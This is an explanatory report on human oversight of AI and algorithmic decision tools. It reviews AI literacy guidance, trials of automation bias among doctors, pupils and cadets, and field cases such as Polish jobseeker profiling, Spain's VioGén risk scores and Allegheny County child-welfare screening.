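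Germany's Bundesnetzagentur suggests three stages of training for AI literacy. Staff first learn the basics of data and AI, including machine learning, language models and general risks. They then study their organisation's role and the technical aspects, specific risks and legal classification of the AI it uses. The third stage is training for particular roles, for example on technical, legal or ethical aspects. The regulator covers this stage in a single line, although an overseer would have to learn most of her job there. A caseworker whose training stopped after the second stage might be able to explain machine learning and still not know when to overturn a refusal.

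Before designing training, organisations should establish who works with which systems and what could go wrong. The Bundesnetzagentur also recommends that they record the content, duration and participants of their training, check whether it met its goals, and offer refreshers when the technology or its use changes.

The European Commission's *AI Literacy - Questions & Answers* (2025), which Spain's AI supervisory agency AESIA reproduces on its website, states that a human in the loop needs skills suited to the system they are using. For high-risk systems, employers cannot rely on the instructions for use alone. Even a degree in AI may not be enough, depending on the tool. The general literacy duty does not, however, require employers to measure what their staff know.

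These answers predate the softer 2026 wording, which gives employers even more freedom. The Commission notes that penalties are more likely if there is proof that poor training caused an incident. An agency that never tests its caseworkers might therefore discover a gap in their training only after it has harmed claimants.

### General literacy and training for one system

The guidance combines general AI literacy with system-specific training. General literacy covers points that apply to many systems, such as the fact that a language model can invent facts. System-specific training covers the errors, screen and procedures of the product people use. In *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), written for the European think tank interface, Velasco, Pal and Schneider propose matching the depth of training to what each person does with AI, with each tier including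 the content of the previous one.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | What they learn | Evidence the employer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | All staff and contractors | What AI is, which systems the organisation uses, general risks | Record of awareness training |
| Operational | People whose role requires them to use AI | Limits and failures of their systems, how to verify outputs, when to escalate | Training records, with written reasons linking training to roles and risks |
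| Oversight | People who operate or oversee high-risk systems | How to recognise malfunctions, bias and gradual changes in the system's behaviour, and when to override it | Documented assessment of competence, reviewed at least annually or when the system changes |

Only the oversight tier requires an assessment of whether the person can do the job. The caseworker would belong in that tier even if she were junior and had no technical background, while the agency's director might need only the baseline.

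Overseers need more than general knowledge of AI. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions uses an algorithm to flag messages from benefit claimants that may indicate a risk of harm, so that staff can answer urgent ones sooner, according to its official record, *Urgent Journal Messages*. Staff with general AI literacy would know that the algorithm makes mistakes. To oversee it, they would also need to know that the most dangerous mistakes are urgent messages it fails to flag, and what those messages tend to look like. If it mostly missed people who described their distress indirectly, for instance, staff could search for such messages themselves.

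Velasco and colleagues find no published evidence that any AI literacy programme achieves what Article 4 of the AI Act calls for. They suggest three reasons. Employers mostly train people to be productive with AI, so staff may learn to write good prompts without learning to recognise when a model misleads them. Course sellers face no minimum standard and have an incentive to offer something that looks compliant. Researchers also lack suitable tests, because existing ones are mainly for students and the general public. Velasco and colleagues oppose issuing certificates for now because doing so would make untested courses look rigorous.

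The lack of evidence does not mean the courses fail. Velasco and colleagues assessed literacy programmes, not all training that teaches people to catch AI errors. Researchers have tested some of that training in trials.

### Courses in practice

It is hard to find a public description of a course for overseers that states who attends, how many hours it lasts and how the organisation tests attendees. An obvious source is the European Commission's *Living Repository of AI Literacy Practices*, whose April 2025 version contains 28 programmes from organisations that had joined the AI Pact, a voluntary scheme of pledges related to the AI Act. Seventeen came from technology or telecommunications businesses. Only three came from organisations that gave their sector as public administration, and one of those was an Italian firm with at most 15 employees that sells AI legislative services and says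 none of its systems are high-risk.

The European Commission later opened the collection to any interested organisation, and it now has more than 40 entries. The Commission's *Revamped repository of AI literacy practices* includes formal training, workshops, awareness events and peer learning. The Commission checks that contributions are transparent and reliable but does not evaluate or endorse them, and an organisation that copies a listed practice cannot assume that doing so makes it compliant with the law.

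One entry comes from AI & Partners, a Dutch company with between 16 and 49 employees that uses a tool for finding and classifying an organisation's AI systems. Its programme covers all staff and varies by role:

- leaders study the opportunities, risks and ethics of adopting AI;
- technical teams study how AI systems work and how to reduce their risks;
- legal and compliance staff learn to assess risk and apply the rules;
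- human resources staff learn about fairness in AI-assisted recruitment and performance reviews;
- frontline employees who work directly with AI receive foundational training on their rights, their obligations and the practical effects of AI on their role.

AI & Partners combines self-paced modules, workshops with an instructor and exercises based on scenarios. It uses literacy assessments and periodic evaluations to check whether participants can identify risks and apply what they learned. It calls the impact "substantial" but gives no test results, course hours or schedule for refreshers. The content for frontline employees would be too thin for the benefits caseworker, who works directly with AI and also has to correct it. This limits what other organisations can copy, but it isn't a failure by the company, which designed a general literacy programme.

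There is less detail about training for benefits staff. The Independent reports on a Department for Work and Pensions tool for Employment and Support Allowance, a benefit for people whose illness or disability limits their work. The tool receives the claimant's medical conditions but no personal details. According to the department's risk assessment, it has trained its employees to verify the tool's output rather than accept it automatically. This is the right aim, but staff also need to know what to check the output against, such as the rest of the claim if they can see it.

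Police guidance on live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, gives a better idea of what system-specific training has to cover. Under the College of Policing's *Terminology*, an officer assesses each alert, with the system operator's help if needed, before deciding whether to engage with the person. The officer must consider factors to do with the person, the system and the environment, which presumably include a scarf over the chin or poor light. An officer trained only in the law on stopping people might treat every alert as a positive identification.

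Airport security offers a model for refresher training. The EDPS recommends Threat Image Projection, in which software inserts images of fictional threats into X-ray screening at unpredictable intervals. Screeners find out immediately whether they spotted each one, so they practise and get feedback during their normal work. A welfare agency could do something similar with old claims, but it would first have to establish the right decision on each. That is much harder for a dispute about whether somebody is well enough to work than for a picture of a gun.

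There appears to be no published figure for the share of organisations that train their overseers. Velasco and colleagues cite a 2025 World Economic Forum survey in which 77% of employers planned to retrain or upskill staff to work alongside AI, but these are only plans, and learning to work with AI may have nothing to do with checking it. They also cite Eurostat data showing that the share of EU enterprises with at least ten employees using AI rose from 13.5% in 2024 to 20% in 2025, when 55% of large enterprises used it. This suggests a growing need for training but doesn't show how many organisations provide it. The Commission's collection can't be used to estimate the share either, because organisations volunteered their programmes and those without one had no reason to take part.

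### What training cannot supply

According to Gaube and colleagues, training can help an overseer notice and interpret warning signs, but only if those signs are available to her. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, by Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), describes how this can fail. They worked with a bank to examine a hypothetical recruitment system that uses another company's general-purpose AI model to read CVs, score applicants and produce a shortlist. The system's provider may not receive enough technical information from the model's developer to show that the system complies with the AI Act, and the employer may then struggle to oversee it. Even if a course teaches a recruiter that the model sometimes misreads CVs, she can't correct the mistake if she sees only the shortlist.

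Time is a simpler constraint. If the benefits caseworker needs 12 minutes to read a claim properly, she can review 35 in a seven-hour shift. If her manager assigns her 70, she must skim or skip at least half, however good her training. The EDPS checklist includes a maximum workload per shift, no other duties during oversight work, and "cool-down" periods for people who make high-stakes or emotionally demanding decisions. These measures cost money every day, unlike an occasional training course, so an agency that wants to look compliant has a reason to prefer the course.

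Overseers also need authority that their managers respect. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers were formally allowed to override it, but according to the EDPS, they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Better training would have solved only some of these problems. The checklist's remedy is to put the power to override in the job description and to let operators halt the whole system without fear of reprisal.

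Training might have helped more in the Basque Country, where judges and police officers use a tool that estimates the risk of severe violence by a partner. The EDPS reports that many of them lacked the training to interpret the tool's scores and were unsure how to use them in their decisions. An organisation whose overseers perform poorly should therefore find out why before paying for training.

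In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, 12 psychologists and computer scientists with grading experience checked an AI system's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Afterwards, they asked for a clearer account of their role and responsibilities, and for information about the AI's strengths, weaknesses and reasoning. They also wanted to contribute something meaningful and to discuss cases with other overseers.

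Some overseers felt bored or useless. One, who had concentrated on tests with full marks, felt guilty about lowering grades, since the students would have kept their points if nobody had intervened. Such guilt may make overseers hesitate to correct errors that favour the person affected, even if they recognise them.

The workshop was short, and its twelve participants, mostly students or doctoral researchers, cannot represent overseers in general. But the recruiters and bankers in the Joint Research Centre's study also asked for clearer guidance. A short briefing could have explained the graders' role to them, though two of the workshop's four groups preferred to change the software. They designed a screen with no accept or reject button for individual tests, so that overseers would not feel they had to judge every one.

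## Training trials: whether instruction makes better overseers

There is little good evidence that instruction makes people better overseers. To test this, researchers would have to train a random half of a group, then test everyone some time later on a mix of correct outputs and errors that the course did not cover. Few studies have done anything close to this. The best-known trials with doctors trained everyone who took part, and the studies that varied the training mostly used school pupils or university students. The studies that varied the training suggest that experiencing a system's failures works better than reading or hearing about them, but may protect people only against the kinds of failure they have experienced.

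### Trained doctors and a faulty chatbot

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a 2024 model, alongside conventional references. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups chose to read the recommendations.

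Three reviewers, who did not know each physician's group, scored the diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Physicians with error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those with some faulty ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

The loss in the cases with faulty advice was probably about twice the average, because the average includes three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the errors made no difference to those three, the physicians lost about 28 points on each of the others. They still named the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of all their cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. On the same assumption, they got about 62% of the cases with faulty advice right. Some of them never looked at the advice, so the 62% is not quite a detection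 rate.

The trial shows that trained doctors remain vulnerable to wrong advice, but it does not show whether training helps, because every participant had taken the course. The results fit two possibilities equally well: untrained physicians would have lost 28 points overall instead of 14, in which case the course halved the damage, or they would also have lost 14, in which case it did nothing.

The trial measured the harm done by wrong advice, but it had no group that received the same errors from a human, so it also does not show that the physicians deferred to the chatbot because it was a machine. A physician might follow a mistaken note from a senior colleague just as readily. The distinction matters for training because, if doctors are too trusting of advice in general, a course on how chatbots work may be less useful than practice in checking any second opinion.

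The same group had earlier tested whether trained physicians benefit from a language model at all, in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*. Of the 58 physicians who completed the trial, those with the model scored 71.4% and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. By contrast, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to a language model did not significantly improve physicians' reasoning.

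The two trials do not show that training caused the difference, because the Pakistani researchers randomised access to the model but not the training, and the trials involved different doctors in different places. The researchers nonetheless concluded that their result underscored the need for AI education. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the trained physicians who used it. The physicians must have rejected some of its correct answers, or asked questions that did not prompt them, so the course had not taught them to get the most from the model.

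Studies that test doctors before and after a course have a similar problem. In *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence*, general practitioners and internists made better decisions on test cases when they used AI after a tailored course. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the course from the effect of the AI, because no group used the AI without taking the course. They considered adding such a group but expected few doctors to repeat long tests without education in return.

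### Warnings at the moment of decision

If trained doctors still follow wrong advice, a hospital could try to warn them when they are about to do so. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 72 trained physicians. They received six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three. According to its listing on DecenTrialz, the trial required at least ten hours of structured training on a language model, including practice in evaluating its output.

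A random half of the physicians also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, meant to give them realistic expectations. The second was a rating of the recommendation for each case, shown as a number and a coloured traffic light. The researchers averaged ratings from three language models from different families to produce it. Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations, but the confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be small.

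The gain is about half the size of the 14-point loss in the 2025 trial, but this does not establish that the cues reversed half of that loss. The trials used different versions of ChatGPT, and the later trial had no group with error-free advice. It also did not test the two cues separately.

The traffic light may also be less reliable in real use, because the researchers planted the errors in the trial, and other language models may find planted errors fairly easy to spot. Models trained on similar data may make the same mistake, and then the light would stay green. A physician who had learned to rely on it might be less careful than one who had never seen it.

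A general warning is easier to provide than a rating for each case, but seems less effective. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people difficult logic questions from an American law school admission test, and asked them to estimate how many beans were in a jar. Everyone answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. Some saw the advice with a disclaimer urging them to check it, some with uncertain words highlighted, and some saw guidance that left out the final answer.

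These measures led people to follow wrong advice less often, but generally they followed good advice less often too. Only the disclaimer improved people's choices about when to rely on the model, and only on the logic questions. Participants also tended to gain more confidence when they had wrongly relied on the model or on themselves. Answering first evidently did not solve the problem, which fits Agudo and colleagues' finding that people often abandon a correct first judgment once they see the AI's.

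Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau had participants classify images with the help of an AI whose advice grew worse during the experiment. Urging participants to be sceptical did not improve performance and tended to worsen it, according to *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, a report by their research centre, TRR 318.

The wording of a warning may matter. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), Vicente and Matute gave participants in a medical task either the percentage of an AI's recommendations that were wrong or the equivalent accuracy rate. They report that emphasising the risk of error did more to protect people from the AI's mistakes. The benchmark cue in the 2026 physician trial used accuracy, so a version that stated the error rate might have worked better.

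A rating for each case could work better than a general warning because the overseer learns which outputs to doubt, instead of becoming more suspicious of them all. The results of *Engaging with AI* (2025) are consistent with this. People became better at following right suggestions and rejecting wrong ones when they saw how confident the AI was, or when the AI asked them questions about the decision. Charts of the AI's past performance, which contain no information about the present case, seemed to make people rely on it more even when it was wrong.

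### Reading about errors and experiencing them

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned high school seniors to read or not read a text explaining how ChatGPT works, what its limitations are and how to use it properly. All the students then solved maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong.

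The students adopted 52.1% of the wrong recommendations, and the text did not significantly reduce this. According to the University of Warwick's summary of the study, students who had read the text were more likely to ignore correct advice. The text may have made them warier of ChatGPT without helping them tell wrong solutions from right ones. They would have had to work through the puzzle to do that, which is a skill that an explanation of language models does not teach.

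A workshop with practice seems to have done more. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, studied 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. In a two-hour workshop, 76 of them learned how language models produce wrong answers, discussed common problems in the output, and practised judging and revising prompts. Two days later, all the pupils used a chatbot to solve six science problems unlike any in the workshop.

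The researchers suggested a prompt for each problem. Half of the prompts left out important information and tended to produce poor answers, but the pupils did not know this.

| What pupils did | With workshop | Without workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a poor prompt | 52% | 67% |
| Accepted a good prompt | 74% | 79% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 59% | 28% |

Pupils who had attended the workshop were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct, and their final answers were modestly better. The difference between the groups on good prompts was small enough to be chance, but a direct test of whether the workshop affected poor prompts more than good ones was not statistically significant. The results therefore don't establish that the pupils became more discerning rather than more suspicious. Pupils were also rejecting prompts in this task,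 which is different from overriding an answer.

The school's timetable, not chance, decided which classes attended the workshop. Another 27 pupils attended but missed the test, and if they were weaker than average, the results make the workshop look better than it was. Pupils' own ratings of how well they understood ChatGPT and how they monitored their thinking did not reliably predict what they did. An agency may therefore learn very little about a course by asking caseworkers whether they now feel able to question the system.

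The clearest comparison between telling trainees something and having them experience it comes from an older study that did not involve modern AI. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) had engineering students run a simulated life support system for a spacecraft. The students practised finding faults by hand for four hours, then returned on another day and learned to use an automated aid that raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair.

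The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For one group, the aid worked perfectly throughout training. For the other, it missed two of ten faults, and the experimenter gave the students feedback on which faults they had detected. Everyone then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled nine faults correctly, missed one, later missed another, and finally gave a wrong diagnosis.

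| Failure of the aid | Students fooled, warning only | Students fooled, warning and experience |
|---|---|---|
| First missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
| Wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The warning alone helped little, but after a single real failure, the students who had only been warned did almost as well as the others. Neither group was prepared for the wrong diagnosis. Students who had learned that the aid could miss an alarm watched more closely while it was silent, but did not check its diagnoses more carefully. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the opposite result, in which students who had experienced wrong diagnoses checked later ones more thoroughly but paid no more attention when the aid was silent.

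Overseers may therefore need to practise on every important kind of error their system makes. For example, if staff at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions trained only on messages that its algorithm had flagged unnecessarily, they might not get better at finding the urgent ones it missed.

Practice in checking also has limits. About a fifth of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had looked at all the information that disproved it. They needed to interpret the readings better rather than be more vigilant. The analysis also included only 23 students, who were tested on the same day they were trained.

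Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions" and affects experts as well as novices. The spacecraft experiment was more encouraging. Training did not eliminate the bias, but it cut one kind of error by more than three quarters at the first failure. A reduction that large may be enough to justify an organisation paying for a course.

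### When a little knowledge goes with more reliance

A short course might do harm if it makes people more confident without making them competent. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) found possible signs of this among 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

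Horowitz and Kahn combined a quiz about AI, exposure to news and conversation about it, and experience with programming and AI applications into one measure of background. People with the least background changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with somewhat more and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

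The researchers' measure counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, and they randomly chose whether the advice was correct. The curve therefore shows that people with a little background relied on AI more, but not that this led them to make more mistakes. The top of the knowledge scale also represents only the 25 participants who answered both quiz questions correctly.

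No one in the study took a course, and people who follow AI news may differ from others in many ways, so the results cannot show what would happen if an employer taught a novice the basics. In Puppart and Aru's trial, a short text made students follow correct advice less, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a little instruction always increases reliance.

More knowledge may not cure overconfidence either. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a later study in which people who used ChatGPT overestimated how well they had done, and those who knew more about AI overestimated by more. Someone who feels competent with a tool may see less reason to check its work.

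Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the aircraft task with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, where all students learn about AI and military decisions. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the AI was wrong on the easier aircraft, the cadets followed it an estimated 8% of the time, against 18% for the comparison group, after adjusting for differences such as sex and knowledge of AI.

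The academy's teaching might explain this, but so might the kind of person who goes there. The cadets were also much better at the task. In practice rounds without advice, they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, barely better than guessing. People who can recognise an enemy aircraft need advice less and can tell when it is wrong. The researchers adjusted for skill as well, but five practice rounds give only a rough measure of it.

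In the aircraft experiments, cadets showed no clear tendency to defer more to a machine than to a person. They changed their answers 6.5% of the time after advice from the AI and 6.1% after advice from a human analyst, a difference that could easily be chance. How well the adviser had been tested mattered more, and cadets switched almost twice as often when they read that it had undergone extensive testing.

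### Whether training reduces false overrides

Overseers also do harm by rejecting correct outputs, which warnings about automation bias can make people forget. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

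None of the studies described here shows that instruction made people reject fewer correct outputs.

| What people received | Effect on wrong outputs | Effect on right outputs |
|---|---|---|
| A text about ChatGPT (Puppart and Aru) | No significant change | People rejected more of them |
| Experience of missed alarms (Bahner and colleagues) | People noticed more missed faults but accepted a wrong diagnosis as often | Not reported |
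| Disclaimers, highlighting or partial answers (Bo and colleagues) | People followed fewer of them | People generally followed fewer of them |
| A West Point education (Kahn and colleagues) | Cadets followed fewer of them | No clear difference from the public |
| Accuracy cues and traffic lights (Qazi and colleagues) | Overall score rose by 7.6 points | Included in the overall score |

The West Point result for correct advice is hard to interpret because many of the recorded rejections were probably trials in which participants had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of all trials and the public in 45.1%. Only about half of the trials contained correct advice, so taken literally, these figures would mean that both groups rejected around nine in ten correct recommendations and followed correct advice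 less often than the public followed wrong advice.

The loan officer in the earlier example catches 60% of the system's errors but rejects 4% of its correct decisions, which raises total errors from 50 to 58 per 1,000 cases. If a course on automation bias raised her detection rate to 70% but also raised her false override rate to 6%, she would miss only 15 errors but create 57, for a total of 72. A different course that left her detection rate at 60% but halved her false override rate to 2% would reduce the total to 39. A bank that tested only whether she caught more errors would choose the first course, even though it leads to more errors overall.

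This suggests that overseers of accurate systems should practise on correct outputs that look suspicious as well as wrong ones that look plausible. They would need to learn whether each output was correct, because an overseer who never finds out that she wrongly rejected a recommendation has no reason to change her threshold for rejecting them.

Researchers also know little about how long any benefit lasts. The test came two days after the French workshop, and the spacecraft students were tested without delay. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people judged false claims better while talking to an AI chatbot, but over four weeks they became worse at spotting such claims without it. The chatbot was an aid and not a course, but the result shows why testing people while they have an aid can be a misleading measure of what they have learned.

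A large employer could fill some of these gaps cheaply. If a welfare agency has to train 400 caseworkers and can take only 100 each quarter, it could choose the order at random. Those still waiting would be the untrained comparison group that the trials with doctors lacked. After three months, the agency could give both groups the same set of old claims to review, some with correct recommendations, some with errors the course had covered, and some with errors it had not.

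## Deployed systems: what overseers do at work

Field studies follow people who oversee a system as part of their job, with a real workload and consequences for the people they decide about. But researchers seldom know which of the system's outputs were wrong, and much of their evidence is therefore about how often overseers override it. Several of the best-documented systems are old and simple, adding up points from a questionnaire or database. Their overseers still had to accept or change a machine's result about a person, as a loan officer will have to under the AI Act.

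### Job centres in Poland

Polish job centres used a tool that scored 24 items of information about each jobseeker and assigned the person to one of three categories, called profiles. The software took eight of the items, such as age, sex and education, from existing records, and a counsellor supplied the rest by interviewing the person and ticking predefined answers. *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), published by the German internet research institute HIIG, reports that the tool placed 2% of people in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. The third profile was for people who seemed furthest from finding work, and it excluded them from most employment programmes. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, reports that most people in the third profile received no offer of support.

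According to ministry figures cited by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, counsellors used their power to change a profile in only 0.58% of cases. They evidently knew about the option, because 49.3% had used it at least once.

Their working conditions help explain why they used it so rarely. In 2014, each counsellor was responsible for 234 unemployed people on average. The average interview that December lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to fill in. The next year, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. Counsellors had to type a justification to change a profile but not to accept one, and the software warned them that it recorded all such changes. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* adds that staff feared repercussions from supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision.

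A counsellor could be sure that a profile was wrong and still leave it, because correcting it took time she didn't have and exposed her to criticism. These obstacles have little to do with automation bias. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same system, argues that research has concentrated on the limits of human cognition and neglected such factors. It groups them into four types: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology.

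### What a low override rate can show

An override rate of about 0.6% could mean that the tool was wrong in about 0.6% of cases and the counsellors corrected exactly those, or that they missed nearly all of its errors.

With *e*, *h* and *f* again standing for the system's error rate and the overseer's detection and false override rates, the override rate *o* is:

*o* = *h·e* + *f*·(1 − *e*)

The last term cannot be negative, so *h* is at most *o*/*e*. In 10,000 cases, an override rate of 0.6% means 60 changes. If the system made 1,000 errors, overseers corrected at most 60 of them, or 6%, and fewer if any of the changes were wrong.

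| System's error rate | Errors in 10,000 cases | Highest possible detection rate at 60 overrides |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 60 | 100% |
| 2% | 200 | 30% |
| 5% | 500 | 12% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 6% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 3% |

The lowest possible detection rate is zero in every row, because all 60 changes might have been mistakes. To narrow the range, somebody has to estimate the system's error rate independently of the overseers.

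In Poland, it is hard to believe that counsellors rarely corrected the profiling tool because it was accurate. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, found that the tool did not meet basic methodological standards. The data about unemployed people were unreliable, and the designers had misapplied a psychometric model and based the formula on their prior assumptions instead of the results of analysis. Nobody can state the tool's exact error rate, partly because there is no agreed correct profile for each person. If at least one profile in 20 was wrong, counsellors corrected no more than about an eighth of the errors.

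The override rate also misses much of the counsellors' influence, which they exerted before the profile appeared. The 22 predefined reasons why someone might struggle to find work did not include homelessness. One counsellor told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that she ticked "too much competition" if a homeless person's main problem was the lack of an address, and poor job-seeking skills if it was hygiene. Some counsellors skipped questions when they thought they knew the answer. HIIG reports that others adjusted the profile to fit what the person wanted.

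Such choices could help someone whose circumstances didn't fit the form, or harm them if the counsellor guessed wrongly. The override rate doesn't reflect these choices, and the unemployed person couldn't correct them because counsellors were told to hide the answer options. A regulator who examined only the override rate would therefore have underestimated both the counsellors' discretion and the risk of its misuse.

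A high override rate doesn't prove good oversight either. In Green's review, American judges who overrode risk assessment tools usually made the decisions worse, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Green also mentions London police officers who judged live facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. The London finding is more useful than an override rate because researchers checked the officers' judgments against whether the matches were correct.

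The Polish government abolished profiling after complaints from job centres, criticism from its audit office and a ruling by the Constitutional Court. In an official evaluation described by AlgorithmWatch, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. Despite these objections, staff rarely overrode the tool.

### Domestic violence scores in Spain

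Spanish police have used VioGén since 2007 to estimate whether a woman who reports violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm-auditing organisation Eticas, describes the version then in use. An officer recorded whether each of 35 risk indicators, such as threats or jealousy, was present. The software added up the weights of those present and assigned one of five risk levels, from "unappreciated" to extreme. The level determined what protection the woman received and how soon police reassessed her case, from within 72 hours at the extreme level to every 60 days at the low level.

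Officers could raise the level but not lower it. They kept the software's result in 95% of cases, but Eticas takes this figure from a 2014 work by Zurita Bayona, which predates several revisions of the system. Eticas also cites a 2020 study that observed officers relying more on the score when the pandemic increased their workload.

By the same arithmetic, if the software set the level too low in 10% of cases, officers corrected at most half of these errors. If it set the level too high in another 10%, they corrected none, because the rules did not allow them to lower it. This restriction makes some sense if failing to protect a woman in danger is far worse than protecting one who is safe. It also prevents a tired or prejudiced officer from removing protection the software has recommended.

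Raising a woman's level takes police time, however. An officer who raised every doubtful case could overload the colleagues who carry out the checks and leave them less time for women in greater danger. The system's developers set the boundaries between levels partly to match the resources available for protection, and that decision limits what an officer can do for any one woman.

The deaths of women the software rated below high risk have drawn the most criticism. BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* reports Eticas' finding that 71 women killed by partners or former partners between 2003 and 2021 had previously reported abuse. Those with cases in VioGén had risk levels of "negligible" or "medium".

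This pattern is alarming, but it doesn't show how many errors officers should have caught. In 2021, about 99% of active cases were at medium level or below, so even a score unrelated to danger would have put nearly all the deaths at those levels. A good score could also produce part of the pattern, because women at the high and extreme levels get protection that may save their lives. To assess the officers, researchers would need to know whether each file contained a reason to raise the level.

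Unlike Poland, Spain kept its system, VioGén, and revised it. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that the government announced major changes in January 2025, after officials faced questions about how well VioGén worked. Under the revised version, women are no longer told that they are at "no risk", and police must provide more detailed information, according to StopVAW's *Spain* (2025). An official quoted by Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy (2025) said that new indicators and better calibration reduce the risk of error.

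A new police protocol followed on 1 July 2025. *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy, 2025) describes it as a single document that replaces several earlier instructions and specifies what police should do in complex cases. Police units attended training sessions on it. Most of these changes concern the score, the information it is based on and the procedure that follows. They could make women safer even if officers keep accepting 95% of the results, because a more accurate score leaves fewer errors to catch.

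### Child welfare screeners in Pennsylvania

The Allegheny County case, which Green counts as an exception to his pessimism, is valuable because researchers could identify which scores a technical fault had made wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied workers who answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide whether the county should investigate. From August 2016, a tool gave most calls a risk score from 1 to 20. If it estimated a very high risk that the authorities would later remove a child from home, it labelled the call a "mandatory screen-in". Workers needed a supervisor's approval to close such a call without an investigation.

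The fault caused the tool to miscalculate some of its inputs, for example by recording zero where a family had a history with child welfare services. Most scores were right or nearly right. The researchers later recalculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with what the workers had seen and done. Their data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the tool was introduced.

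| Calls | Share that workers sent for investigation |
|---|---|
| All calls | About 45% |
| All calls with a "mandatory" label | 66% |
| Calls with a "mandatory" label by mistake | 57% |
| Calls with a score of 11 to 15 that should have been higher | Almost 60% |
| Other calls with a score of 11 to 15 | About 30% |

Workers closed 34% of all calls labelled "mandatory" and 43% of those labelled that way by mistake, so they were somewhat more sceptical of wrong labels. They did better when the tool underestimated the risk. Among calls with scores of 11 to 15, they sent calls for investigation about twice as often if the true score was higher than the one shown. These investigations were also worthwhile more often, with social workers opening a case in more than half of them, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

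De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons this oversight worked. The workers heard the call and could look up the original records, which still showed the history the tool had missed. They had also made these decisions without a score before 2016. The Polish counsellors could draw on their own interviews, but had only a few minutes for each one. Both systems made overriding the tool harder than accepting its result, so an obstacle such as needing a supervisor's approval does not always stop overseers who have good information and time to use it.

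The study measured whether workers noticed when a score differed from what the tool should have calculated. A correctly calculated score can still be wrong about a child, and in that case the records would give the worker no such warning. The 57% is also an imperfect measure of failure, because a call with a mistaken label may deserve an investigation for other reasons. And because the faulty scores were not randomly assigned, the affected families may have differed from the others in other ways.

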